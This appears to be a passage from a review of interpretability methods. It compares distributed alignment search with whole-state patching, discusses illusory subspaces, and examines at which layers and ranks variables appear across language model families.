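At most earlier locations, the right reference is the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, which has to be measured. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six models of up to one billion parameters, for 78 tasks and every second layer. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 locations that the change of input could reach. The median excess at those locations was 0.14 times the total effect. They found similar results in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, but tested these on only three tasks.

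One task uses movie reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", which the model should sum up as "great" or "terrible". In the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replacing the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 produced 9% of the total effect, while swapping one DAS direction at the same place produced 86%. Little of what the model passes on from there affects the answer, but someone who saw only the second number would conclude that the sentiment passes through that word at that layer.

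At 4,300 locations, DAS changed the output but whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Two words can carry a variable jointly, so Tanyel and Ayvaz also patched each location together with another part of the sentence, and still found no significant positive effect. The median DAS effect at these locations was 4% of the total effect, but one in ten exceeded 43%. A map that counts every significant DAS effect would mark all 4,300 locations as places where the model holds the variable.

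Many of these effects depend on attention. The state at a word affects how strongly later positions attend to it, and a learned direction can raise this attention even where copying the entire source state leaves it unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured this by fixing all later attention weights at their values from the base run. Whole-state patching then kept 90% of its summed effect over all locations, while DAS kept 25% of its summed effect at the 4,300 locations. For "cherished", the DAS effect fell from 0.86 to 0.09 times the total effect, about what whole-state patching gives.

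The share of the DAS effect that depends on attention also differs by task. For negation and question-word tasks, fixing attention removed 57% to 72% of the effect, depending on the model, but for agreement it removed only 16% to 26%. Comparing "any" with subject number in one model can therefore mean comparing effects that arise in different ways.

In earlier layers too, changing the loss can bring the effect of DAS close to that of whole-state patching, but only if DAS is trained to match the effect of whole-state patching at the same location. DAS trained to match the total effect still exceeded whole-state patching by a median of 0.09 times the total effect, nearly as much as with cross-entropy (0.11). An effect size obtained with the matched target is not independent evidence, because DAS was trained to match it. The learned direction can still provide evidence about how few dimensions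 are enough to reproduce the effect of the whole state.

### The published scores re-examined

Tanyel and Ayvaz also reanalyzed the *CausalGym* scores. The median ratio of the DAS score to the whole-state patching score was between 2.1 and 3.1 at each of the nine model sizes. DAS scored higher than whole-state patching in 251 of 261 combinations of task and size. The other six methods, which do not train on the effect of the swap, did so in only 112 of 1,740 cases. On selectivity, DAS beat whole-state patching on the median task only in the 14M and 31M models.

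They also found an error in the released code, which passed the token positions of the two sentences in swapped order. This makes no difference if both sentences have the same number of tokens up to the chosen word, as they do in all ten negation and question-word tasks. In the other 19 tasks, the code read the wrong token for 12% to 100% of the training pairs, and sometimes read padding after the end of a sentence.

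Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the order and re-ran the 19 tasks in the five Pythia models with up to 410M parameters. The direction computed from the difference between the average states of the two groups of sentences had scored 0.58 to 0.78 times as high as whole-state patching, and after the correction it scored 0.96 to 0.98 times as high. Directions from linear classifiers also rose to nearly the level of whole-state patching. Retrained DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as whole-state patching, and higher than every other method. The error had made the simpler methods look worse than they are, but it did not cause DAS to score higher than whole-state patching.

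The trend over model size also holds, at least on the ten tasks that the error could not affect. The average of their published DAS scores is 4.4 at 14M and 10.6 at 6.9B. Their average selectivity rises from 1.2 at 14M to 2.2 at 410M and 1B, then falls to 1.3 at 6.9B. For the larger models, the other 19 tasks need to be re-run before anyone relies on their exact scores.

Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the maps at every layer for six models. In Pythia 1B, the path that Arora and colleagues described for negation, through "that" and the auxiliary verb to the main verb, matched the locations where whole-state patching has its largest effect. But the DAS map also has scores of 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect at the word "No" in layers 6 to 8, where whole-state patching gives at most 0.06. Part of the map therefore shows where a swap can change the output rather than where the model carries the negation.

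Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported that a one-dimensional DAS direction for sentiment in Pythia 1.4B scored 109.8% when they swapped it at every position of a layer. Patching the whole state there scores exactly 100%. Tanyel and Ayvaz used the same code in seven models and obtained scores from 79% in the small Qwen2.5 model to 199% in Pythia 410M. Most of these apparent differences in the strength of sentiment could be noise, because each model had fewer than 30 test prompts and the range of uncertainty included 100% in six of the seven. For Pythia 1.4B, the range ran from 85% to 137%.

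### The dispute over illusory subspaces

Researchers had argued about what a successful swap proves before anyone systematically measured the excess. Makelov, Lange and colleagues warned in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024) that a learned subspace can work through a dormant pathway. Such a subspace mixes a direction along which the state varies with the input but does not affect the output with one along which the state affects the output but does not vary with the input. Swapping along the mixture uses a difference that the model ignores to change the state along the direction that affects its answer.

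Their toy network writes its input into a three-number state along (1, 0, 1) and reads its output along (0, 2, 1). Raising the input by 1 raises the output by 1, entirely through the third number. For the same change in input, a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 moves the state by (0.5, 0.5, 0), which leaves the third number unchanged. The output still rises by 1 because it counts the second number twice. As Tanyel and Ayvaz point out, swapping along this illusory direction has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state, so comparing effect sizes would not reveal the illusion.

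Makelov and colleagues also found such an illusion in a language model, on the task of naming who received an object. Patching one direction in an MLP component reduced the model's preference for the original name by 46.7%, while patching the whole component increased it by 8%. They considered the residual stream less prone to these illusions and judged a direction there to be largely faithful to the model's computation. Yet patching that direction also had a larger effect than patching the whole residual stream state, 140.7% against 123.6%.

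Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a reply the same year, arguing that such effects can still be meaningful and that well-supported cases could be "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". A pathway that only a swap activates is still part of the network. Tanyel and Ayvaz leave this question open, because whole-state patching measures how much of an effect the model produces on its own but does not settle how to interpret the rest. The claim that two models use the same variable concerns what they do on ordinary inputs, so an effect that appears only under a learned swap does not support that claim, whether or not one calls the effect an illusion.

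*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, a search that may use any nonlinear map can match a network to any high-level account. Every model would then appear to contain every variable, and agreement between models would be uninformative. This result does not apply directly to DAS, which may only rotate the state before swapping part of it. But Sutter and colleagues also observed that interchange intervention accuracy with linear maps sometimes exceeded the network's own accuracy, and they suggested that the map may learn part of the task itself. Restricting the search to linear maps is also not enough to prevent the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured, which needs only a single direction.

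Another concern is that a swap can create states that the model never produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, give a geometric example. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its center. They also tested three common methods on trained networks, including a variant of DAS, and found that with each method the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another.

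Grant and colleagues do not consider every such divergence harmful. If the difference does not affect the later layers, the output does not change. Divergence is harmful when it activates pathways that are normally inactive, or changes behavior in ways the test does not check for. Harm also depends on the claim, since a difference that cancels out before the output is harmless for a claim about the answer but not for one about the layers in between. As a partial remedy, they added a loss term that keeps altered states close to natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

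A rank-one swap can activate an unusual pathway with a change of ordinary size, so checking the size of the swap would not be enough to detect the problem. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that such a swap never moves the state farther than whole-state patching does.

### What a comparison between models needs to report

Using interchange intervention accuracy instead of the log odds-ratio does not solve these problems. Accuracy can show that DAS has a larger effect than whole-state patching only when whole-state patching fails on some pairs. At about half of the earlier locations where DAS had a larger effect, its accuracy was also significantly higher, with a median of 0.33 against 0.16 for whole-state patching. At the last state, both methods succeeded on every pair in 317 of the 1,103 cases where DAS had a larger effect, so accuracy did not show the difference.

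Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting whole-state patching beside every learned effect. Their check needs at most five patched runs per test pair and no further training, so cost is no obstacle. A comparison between models needs a few more figures:

- the accuracy and the total effect for each model and task, using the text format that the model expects;
- the learned effect and the whole-state effect at the same location, both as multiples of the total effect and with ranges of uncertainty;
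- the loss, the number of training steps and the rank, which should be the same in every model;
- the score on a control task and in an untrained copy of each model, because these show how much the search can achieve without the variable;
- the effect that remains when attention stays fixed.

If patching the whole state at a location has no effect, an effect from patching a learned subspace there should not count as a shared variable, however similar it is in the two models. If the learned subspace has a larger effect than the whole state, the excess should not count as extra strength. A smaller effect does not indicate failure, since a variable may need several directions or several words.

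Control tasks and whole-state patching are both needed. A control task measures how easily a search can force arbitrary answers on a particular model, but it gives no reference value for a single location. Whole-state patching gives that value, but a direction can match it and still use the wrong pathway, as the toy network shows. The measurements by Tanyel and Ayvaz meet many of these requirements across six families at the last state. Inside the network, their full maps cover only rank-one swaps in models with up to one billion parameters.

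## Whether variables appear at comparable layers

The convergence view predicts that a variable appears at the same relative depth in every capable model, while the shared-function view predicts only that the steps of a computation come in the same order. To test either prediction, researchers have to reduce each model's map to a few layer numbers, which depend on how they count layers and how sharply the scores peak.

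### Counting layers

Researchers compute relative depth in different ways. If a model has L layers numbered from 0, the state after layer l has passed through l + 1 of them, so its relative depth is (l + 1)/L. In a 16-layer model, the state after layer 8 is therefore at 9/16, or 56%. Dividing the layer number by the total instead gives 50%. The two methods always differ by one layer, which is 6 percentage points in a 16-layer model and 2 in a 48-layer one.

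Both conventions can appear in a single paper. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places layer 23 of the 32-layer model Mistral-7B at 75% depth in its main table and at 72% in an appendix. Other researchers count the token vectors that enter the first layer as layer 0, so their layer 16 of 32 is at exactly 50%. All percentages below use the number of layers the state has passed through.

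Comparisons of layers across models also have to use the same word position. A variable moves to later words as the layers progress, so the search finds it best in an early layer at the word that introduces it and in a late layer at the final word. Two researchers who search different words of the same sentence would report different depths for the same model.

### Flat curves and the best layer

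Suppose two 16-layer models have identical maps, in which a swap flips 96% of pairs at every layer from 6 to 12. With 100 test pairs, sampling noise typically moves each score by about two points. The highest score may fall on layer 6 in one model and layer 12 in the other, so their best layers would appear to be 44% and 81% of the way through the network even though their maps are identical.

Noise can also make the best layers of two models agree. If swaps work only at layers 7 and 8 in one model but at every layer from 2 to 14 in another, the second model's best layer may still be layer 8 by chance. Two depths drawn at random from the middle half of a network differ on average by 17 percentage points of the network's depth, and 36% of pairs are within 10 points of each other. It is safer to compare the whole range of layers that score about as high as the best one, or the layer at which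 the score first reaches half its maximum.

DAS results can vary this little across layers. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, searched every layer of models from three families on multiple-choice questions such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?" It tested two variables, the position of the right option in the list and the letter that labels it. To distinguish them, the source inputs list the options in a different order and with different letters. Swapping in the source's position should make the model choose the letter at that position in the base question, while swapping in the source's letter should make it produce that letter.

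| Interchange intervention accuracy of DAS | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, average over layers | 79% | 78% | 76% |
| Position, best layer | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Letter, average over layers | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Letter, best layer | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The scores are similar across the families, but they contain little information about depth. In Gemma-2, the average layer scores 95% for the letter and the best scores 100%, so many layers must be nearly as good as the best. This is partly because the average uses the better score among the searched words at each layer, so a variable that moves from one word to another can score well throughout.

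Mueller and colleagues describe layer-by-layer results for one model per task. In Gemma-2, the position variable moves from the correct option's letter to the last token in the middle layers, and the letter variable appears at the last token only after that. For the country in which a city lies, DAS did best at layers 18 and 19 of 26, or 73% to 77% of the way through the model. In Llama-3.1, a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition appeared in the middle layers, but even the best layer scored only 66%. The same search was at chance in Gemma-2, so the variable's location can't be compared between the two models. The search probably failed there because Gemma-2 splits numbers into single digits and Llama-3.1 does not.

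### Models with more layers

The most direct evidence on depth and width comes from Kumon and Yanaka, who studied filler-gap dependencies. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", the word "who" (the filler) is the object of "liked", so "her" cannot follow, though it can follow "The man knows that the teacher liked". The variable is whether the verb's object has already appeared.

The experiments used whole-state patching in Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B and in Gemma 3 1B and 12B. Besides the residual stream, they patched the outputs of attention components, MLPs and single attention heads, since different heads can produce similar states in the stream. The control sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of", had related words about as far apart as those in the filler-gap sentences. They gave a different pattern, so the filler-gap pattern does not come from distance alone.

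In Pythia 1B, the effect at the verb rises sharply around layer 7, at a relative depth of 50%. Two of the three heads with the largest effects are in that layer, and the third is in layer 9. Earlier MLPs process the filler at its own position, the heads move that information to the verb, and later MLPs there turn it into a prediction. The same three heads had the largest effects in twenty sentences from real English text. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied the outputs of these heads by up to 1.5, the model's grammatical judgments on filler-gap sentences mostly improved or stayed the same, which supports the claim that the heads matter in ordinary use.

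The 2.8B and 6.9B models, which differ only in width, had similar profiles. Both process the dependency earlier than the 16-layer Pythia 1B, as do the Gemma models, which have 26 and 48 layers. Kumon and Yanaka don't specify whether "earlier layers" refers to the layer's number or its fraction of the total, but relative depth is lower either way, since a layer number below 7 in a 32-layer model means a depth below 25%.

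This is evidence against a constant relative depth. Training data cannot explain the shift within Pythia, because all sizes were trained on the same data. Linking a verb to its filler may take a limited number of steps, which a deeper network completes within a smaller fraction of its layers, but the experiments do not test this explanation. The evidence within Pythia is also a single jump from 16 to 32 layers, and the 16-layer model has the fewest parameters of the three. In Gemma, the training text and other details differ as well.

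The search method can also affect the layers at which a variable seems to appear. When Kumon and Yanaka trained DAS on the attention outputs of Pythia 1B, it scored lower than patching, mainly in the early and middle layers. Someone who relied on DAS would have attributed more of the effect to later layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz found the opposite error in the residual stream, where DAS had effects at locations that patching showed to be inactive. A difference in depth between two models is therefore hard to interpret unless the method is the same in both.

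### Answer correctness in eleven models

Cho and colleagues compared more models, but they located the variable with probes rather than interventions. They gave each model questions from TruthfulQA, each paired with a right or wrong answer. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. At every layer, they trained a linear classifier on the last token's state to tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUC in the table is the chance that the classifier ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.50.

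| Model | Best layer (from 0) | Layers | Relative depth | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 11 | 12 | 100% | 0.80 |
| GPT-2 Medium (355M) | 23 | 24 | 100% | 0.84 |
| GPT-2 Large (774M) | 35 | 36 | 100% | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 8 | 16 | 56% | 0.93 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 12 | 28 | 46% | 0.97 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16 | 32 | 53% | 0.92 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 16 | 28 | 61% | 0.91 |
| Qwen2 7B | 20 | 28 | 75% | 0.94 |
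| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 | 48 | 69% | 0.95 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 15 | 26 | 62% | 0.93 |
| Mistral 7B | 23 | 32 | 75% | 0.92 |

The best layer is the last one in all three GPT-2 models and between 46% and 75% of the way through the others. Cho and colleagues write that it moves earlier as models grow, but the table shows no such trend within Llama (56%, 46%, 53%) or Qwen (61%, 75%, 69%). The trend comes from the difference between GPT-2 and the other models. The GPT-2 models are also the only ones in the table without instruction tuning, the additional training that teaches a model to follow requests, so size may not be the cause. The choice of layer is also imprecise. The AUC of most models varied by 0.02 or more between test splits, and several layers near the best one may be equally good.

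A probe finds the layers where correctness can be decoded, which may not be the layers where the model uses it. Information tends to stay in the residual stream until a later layer overwrites it, so a probe can do well long after the relevant computation is over. But swapping the state at a word stops having an effect once later layers and positions have read the information they use from it. The best layer for a probe can therefore differ from the best layer for a swap, even within one model.

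Cho and colleagues also measured how similar the directions of the same probes are between layers. They found three phases, with boundaries at about 30% and 70% of the depth in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and at about 25% and 60% in the GPT-2 models. GPT-2 thus enters its last phase earlier than the larger models but has a later best layer, so whether it processes correctness earlier or later depends on the measure used.

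### Layers that nobody searched for

Cho and colleagues also ran interventions, but only at the layer they had selected using probes. In Qwen2-7B, adding or subtracting the correctness direction at layer 20 changed the rate of wrong answers by 9.1 percentage points in total, against 0.8 for a random direction. This is evidence that the direction affects the output from layer 20, but they did not test whether intervening at other layers works better. They ran DAS at the selected layer too, so their DAS results don't help compare depths.

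In a similar case from *MIB*, Mueller and colleagues trained DAS in GPT-2 for the task of predicting who receives an object. They used four attention heads that earlier researchers had identified in layers 7 and 8 of 12, so the layers were fixed before training began. Choosing a layer by a rule of thumb creates the same problem. If an experimenter intervenes at the halfway layer of every model, every successful swap will be at 50% depth, and the models will appear to agree only because of the rule. A search can support a claim about depth only if it could have returned a different layer.

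### Concepts and comparisons across families

Three recent studies looked for other mechanisms across the layers of models from several families. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six models a few definitions with the words they define, such as "dried grape" and "raisin", and then a new definition to complete. They looked for a subspace that keeps its structure from one layer to the next. To test it, they corrupted part of the prompt and restored only the subspace component of the state from the intact run. In Llama-3.1 70B, restoring this component recovered up to 98% of what the model lost when the new definition was corrupted, peaking around layer 42 of 80. Because they did not train the subspace to change the output, its effect cannot come from the DAS loss.

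The subspace begins at 48% to 50% of the depth in the three Llama models and at 78%, 79% and 89% in the Qwen2.5 models. The 89% figure, from the 3B model, is weak evidence because random subspaces there often had as large an effect. Even without it, the families differ by almost 30 percentage points. In Llama-3.1 70B, Xu and colleagues found that similar subspaces for four other tasks, including antonyms and capital cities, also begin around layers 38 to 40. This suggests that the starting depth depends more on the model than on the concept.

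Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, asked six models questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" and patched in states from the same question with the numbers swapped. In four Qwen models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, the attention head with the largest effect at the last token is at 64% to 69% of the model's depth. The steps before and after this head also match between Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen2.5-3B, a head in layer 20 feeds two heads in layer 24, which influence neurons in layers 30 and 31 that favor "Yes" or "No". In Qwen3-1.7B, the corresponding layers are 15, 17, and 21 to 22.

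Outside the Qwen family, the strongest candidate head is at 50% depth in Llama-3 8B and 62% in Gemma-2 9B. Bhardia and colleagues conclude that in the other families the relevant information emerges much earlier and is spread over more components than in Qwen. Comparing only the best heads, which are at similar depths in Gemma-2 and Qwen, therefore makes the two mechanisms look more alike than they are.

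In the Qwen models, plotting the state along its two directions of greatest variation separated "Yes" from "No" prompts after the key layer but not before it. This was taken as evidence that the layer creates the signal, but that inference is less secure than the rest of the argument, because a weak signal could already exist before the layer along a direction the plot doesn't show. The patching results are better evidence for the location because they don't depend on the plots.

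Yuan and Su (2026), in *Beyond Language*, expressed 18 reasoning concepts as English, Chinese and French prose, Python code, mathematical notation and structured steps, then looked for the layer where states with the same concept are most alike across forms. They describe a shared subspace in the "middle layers" of five models, but similarity peaks anywhere from 28% of the way through the layers in Mistral-7B to 61% in Qwen2.5-3B. These peaks come from similarity scores rather than interventions, and the underlying correlations are weak, between 0.10 and 0.20. A second measure, the share of neurons that respond about equally to all six forms, peaked one to four layers later in each model.

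Each row of the next table defines a mechanism's location differently, so the numbers are comparable only within a row.

| What the researchers located | Llama | Qwen | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe for correctness (Cho and colleagues) | 46–56% | 61–75% | GPT-2 100%, Gemma-2 62%, Mistral 75% |
| Start of the concept subspace (Xu and colleagues) | 48–50% | 78–89% | |
| Strongest head for comparing numbers (Bhardia and colleagues) | 50% | 64–69% | Gemma-2 62% |
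| Peak similarity of reasoning concepts (Yuan and Su) | 31% | 50–61% | GPT-2 XL 42%, Mistral 28% |

In every row, the variable appears at an earlier relative depth in all the Llama models than in any of the Qwen models. The four tasks have little in common and the methods differ, so this is unlikely to be a quirk of one search. The statistical evidence is not strong, because the rows share some models, including Llama-3.1 8B, which is in three of them. But the pattern suggests that relative depth depends partly on the model family, which is hard to reconcile with each variable having the same relative depth in all models.

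The order of the model families changes with the variable. Correctness appears at a later layer in Mistral-7B than in Llama-3.1 8B, but reasoning concepts appear slightly earlier. Both models have 32 layers, so the number of layers cannot be the only cause. Training text, instruction tuning and the choice of measure could all contribute, and no study in the table varies them one at a time.

### Mechanisms that spread over more components

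A variable may also become harder to assign to any layer as models grow. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained four models from scratch on Wikipedia text and tested whether they represent who did what to whom. The models had 2 to 8 layers and 0.4 to 57 million parameters, not counting the token vectors. With the transformer layers frozen, a simple readout's score for finding the right words rose from 36 to 45 out of 100 as model size increased. The same readout on an untrained network scored 24 to 26.

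This information became easier to extract, but its implementation became more distributed. Neurons that respond to the agent (who performs the action) helped the smallest models but interfered with the task in the larger ones. Neurons that respond to the time of the action remained useful at every size. If the same spread occurs across layers, the curve over depth will be flatter in larger models and the best layer will be less informative.

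This is probably not a general trend. The largest of these models is smaller than most of the Pythia suite, and bigger models show other patterns. Kumon and Yanaka found that the filler-gap mechanism stays concentrated in a few heads at every size they tested. In the Qwen models of Bhardia and colleagues, number comparison depends on two heads at 1.7 and 3 billion parameters but only one at 4 billion. Xu and colleagues report the reverse trend, with smaller models relying less on the concept subspace than Llama-3.1 70B and seeming to distribute the information more widely. Whether a mechanism spreads with scale probably depends on the task.

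### The order of the steps

Across models, the order of the steps varies less than the layers where they occur. Xu and colleagues found the same sequence in the Llama and Qwen2.5 models: one group of attention heads combines the example definitions and words, a later group processes the new definition, and the last layers turn the result into a word. The first group lies in the early-to-middle layers in Llama and the middle-to-late layers in Qwen2.5, so the whole sequence shifts together. The steps of the number-comparison circuit occur in the same order in Qwen models with 28 and 36 layers, and the filler-gap mechanism goes through broadly the same steps in the Pythia and Gemma models.

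Some of this agreement is unavoidable. In any transformer language model, information about an early word has to reach the last position before it can affect the answer there, and the final layers have to produce a word. Sharing this order is not evidence that training led two models to the same algorithm. Agreement is more informative when it involves an intermediate variable that a model could have done without. In the multiple-choice task, for example, a model might have found the right letter without first representing the option's position. Gemma-2 represents the position first and the letter second, as the simple account predicts.

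The evidence on layers favors the shared-function view over the convergence view. Some mechanisms, such as number comparison in Qwen, appear at fairly consistent relative depths within a family, but relative depth differs between families, and for filler-gap dependencies it is lower in deeper models. These differences cannot be products of DAS training, as the artifact view would suggest, because the depths were measured with patching, probes and similarity measures. For the same reason, these results do not establish how the depths of DAS subspaces compare across families. Mueller and colleagues trained DAS at every layer of Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 on the multiple-choice task, so comparing their full curves at a fixed word would test this directly.

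## Whether variables need the same small number of dimensions

The convergence view predicts that a variable's rank, like its depth, will agree across models. Subject number should take up equally few dimensions in every capable model, whether the model's state has 768 dimensions or 5,120. This prediction builds on the low-rank encoding hypothesis, under which a model that uses a variable at some location encodes it there in a subspace of k dimensions, with k far smaller than the state's width, D.

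The word "carries" can stand for three different claims:

- k dimensions are sufficient for control if swapping some subspace of rank k changes the answer as the variable predicts, including on sentences not used in training;
- k dimensions are necessary if no subspace of lower rank does this;
- k dimensions are complete if they hold everything about the variable that the model uses, so that swapping the other D − k dimensions changes none of the answers that depend on it.

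Suppose a model stores whether the subject is singular or plural in two coordinates of its state. Later layers use the first coordinate to choose between "is" and "are", and the second to choose between "it" and "they". Replacing the first coordinate with its value from a sentence with a plural subject turns "is" into "are", so one dimension is sufficient for the verb. At least one is also necessary, since the verb stays the same if no coordinate is replaced. But that dimension is not complete, because the pronoun still matches the original sentence.

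Sufficiency is the easiest claim to establish, and it is trivial at high ranks. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that if a subspace contains the difference between the two states of every pair, swapping it has the same effect as patching the whole state. A set of 400 training pairs has at most 400 such differences, so a subspace of rank 400 can reproduce whole-state patching on those pairs in a model of any width. Evidence for low rank has to come from far smaller subspaces, tested on new sentences.

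### Sweeps and learned boundaries

Most researchers measure rank with a sweep, training a separate subspace at each of several ranks and looking for the smallest rank that scores about as well as the best. Skipping ranks makes the answer less precise. If rank 2 falls short and rank 4 succeeds, the smallest sufficient rank could be 3 or 4. Trying every rank for a state with 1,024 numbers would take 1,024 searches at every location. To avoid this, *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which learns the rank during training.

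Boundless DAS rotates the whole state and swaps the rotated coordinates that lie between two boundaries, b₁ and b₂. Training adjusts the boundaries together with the rotation. The source state contributes to coordinate i with the weight

mᵢ = σ((i − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − i)/β)

and the base state contributes the remaining 1 − mᵢ. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and β sets how gradual the edges are. With boundaries at 100 and 300 and β = 10, coordinate 290 takes 73% of its value from the source and coordinate 310 takes 27%. With β = 1, the shares are above 99.9% and below 0.1%. Training starts with soft edges, which gradient descent can shift, and gradually lowers β. For the final test, each weight becomes exactly 0 or 1.

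Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned to follow instructions. The task was to determine whether a price, such as $3.50, lay between two bounds, such as $1.30 and $8.55. One simple account of the task has two yes-or-no variables: whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. At the best location, the interchange intervention accuracy for these variables was 86%, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy on the task (85%). For two other accounts, one of which used the midpoint of the range, it was only 70% and 72%.

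In the successful searches, each variable ended up with 5% to 10% of the 4,096 dimensions, or roughly 205 to 410. That is a lot for a yes-or-no variable, but it is only an upper bound on the number it needs. Accuracy stayed stable while the subspaces shrank, and the loss Wu and colleagues describe scores only the answer after the swap, so training could settle on a width that works without reaching the smallest one. They also required both variables to have the same width, so the result can't show whether one needs more dimensions than the other.

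### Where one dimension is bound to suffice

The artifact view rests partly on the fact that one dimension is enough at the last state in any model that chooses correctly between two answers. To first order, swapping along a direction a has the effect (w·a)(a·Δ), where w is the gradient and Δ is the difference between the two states. Both w and Δ usually vary from pair to pair, but Tanyel and Ayvaz prove a more general condition: one direction can match the average effect of swapping the whole state if either w or Δ points the same way in every pair.

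At the last state, w meets this condition almost exactly whenever all pairs contrast the same two answers, because the model always scores those answers with the same two word vectors. The result would be the same even if the variable itself were spread over many directions.

Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at this location at ranks 1, 2, 4, 16 and 64. On tasks with two answers, the typical effect at the higher ranks was 0.97 to 1.01 times the effect at rank one in the thirteen models other than Gemma-2. The larger subspaces contained most of the best single direction, and their other dimensions added nothing. One dimension was therefore enough in these models, as one would expect from the task alone.

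In earlier layers, w depends on how the rest of the network processes each sentence. A model might represent the plural of "author" and the plural of "senator" along different directions, which later layers read separately, so no single direction would work for both nouns. Success at rank one in the middle of a network is therefore more informative, provided that patching the whole state also has an effect there. Tanyel and Ayvaz did not measure higher ranks inside the network.

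### Sweeps in models from several families

Steele, Wen and Han (2026) provide evidence from the middle layers in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, which studies how models track the context in which a statement holds. One prompt states that a cup is blue in reality but green in a painting, and ends by mentioning the cup again. The variable is the context a color belongs to. They used DAS to look for a subspace at the final word that would make the model give the color from the painting.

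In Qwen2.5-3B, the swap succeeded on 88.3% of held-out items at rank 1, 96.7% at rank 2, and 100% at ranks 4, 8 and 16. Swapping a random direction succeeded on 58.3%, as did swapping the direction between the average states for the two contexts, so only the margin above this baseline counts as evidence. Steele and colleagues attribute the high baseline to leakage, since some of the painting's color gets through whichever direction they swap.

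These figures overstate the evidence that Qwen needs more than one dimension. The 88.3% came from the weakest of three training runs at rank one, and the average across the three was 96%. In Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, a single trained dimension succeeded on every item, while a random direction succeeded on 58% and 70%, respectively. Steele and colleagues ran the sweep only once in each model.

The Qwen search was also closer to the output, at layer 34 of 36, than the Pythia search at layer 19 of 32 and the Falcon3 search at layer 13 of 22. The Pythia and Falcon3 results are therefore stronger evidence that one dimension can be enough where the output does not guarantee it.

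Steele and colleagues add that their causal rank of 1 to 4 matches a geometric rank. They computed the direction from reality to each of ten kinds of context, including beliefs, dreams and the past, and found that these directions vary along only four or five dimensions. However, the causal rank measures how many dimensions it takes to control a single context, not how many it takes to describe the differences among ten.

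Cho and colleagues used DAS to look for answer correctness in five models, trying ranks from 1 to 32 at the layer where their probes had worked best. They also varied the number of dimensions a probe could use, with directions chosen to track the correctness label.

| Model | Best rank for DAS | AUC at that rank | AUC at rank 32 | Best number of dimensions for a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 | 3 |
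| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 | 5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 | 5 |

DAS works best at the same rank in three of the models, and at rank 5 or below in all five. Cho and colleagues scored the subspaces by AUC, while Steele and colleagues used the share of swaps that change the answer, so their numbers are not comparable. Each result also comes from a single random seed.

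The best number of dimensions varies too much to support fine comparisons between models. For Qwen2 7B on the same TruthfulQA questions, the probe did best with 5 dimensions under one procedure and 12 under another. In the second case, 12 dimensions gave an AUC of 0.929 and 8 gave 0.924, a difference well within the noise. On three other sets of questions, the best number for the same model was 2, 3 or 5. Given this variation within one model, the fact that GPT-2 Large did best with 1 dimension and GPT-2 with 5 is not evidence that they encode correctness differently.

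### Why a score can fall as the rank rises

Cho and colleagues conclude that at most five dimensions carry the causal effect. They cite the low ranks of the best-scoring subspaces and the lower scores at rank 32, which they count as a real decline in every model except Llama. The decline does not support the conclusion, because a larger subspace can contain a smaller one. An experimenter could take a direction that works and add 31 others along which the two states do not differ, or which have no effect on later layers. Swapping the extra directions would change nothing, so some subspace of rank 32 should score as well as the best single direction.

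Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that when all pairs in a task share one readout direction, the largest possible effect is, to first order, the same at every rank from 1 to D − 1. It drops to the effect of whole-state patching at rank D, where the swap replaces the whole state. If the two-number example were part of a state with 4,096 numbers, its best effect would stay at 2.08 up to rank 4,095 and then fall to 1 at rank 4,096.

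A lower score at rank 32 therefore probably means that training failed to find a subspace that exists. The search has far more numbers to fit at this rank. In Qwen2 7B, whose state has 3,584 numbers, a subspace of rank 32 has about 115,000 adjustable numbers. Cho and colleagues saw the same problem in their probes. For GPT-2, the spread of the AUC between test splits grew from 0.003 with one dimension to 0.034 with 32, which is larger than the 0.027 fall in GPT-2's DAS score.

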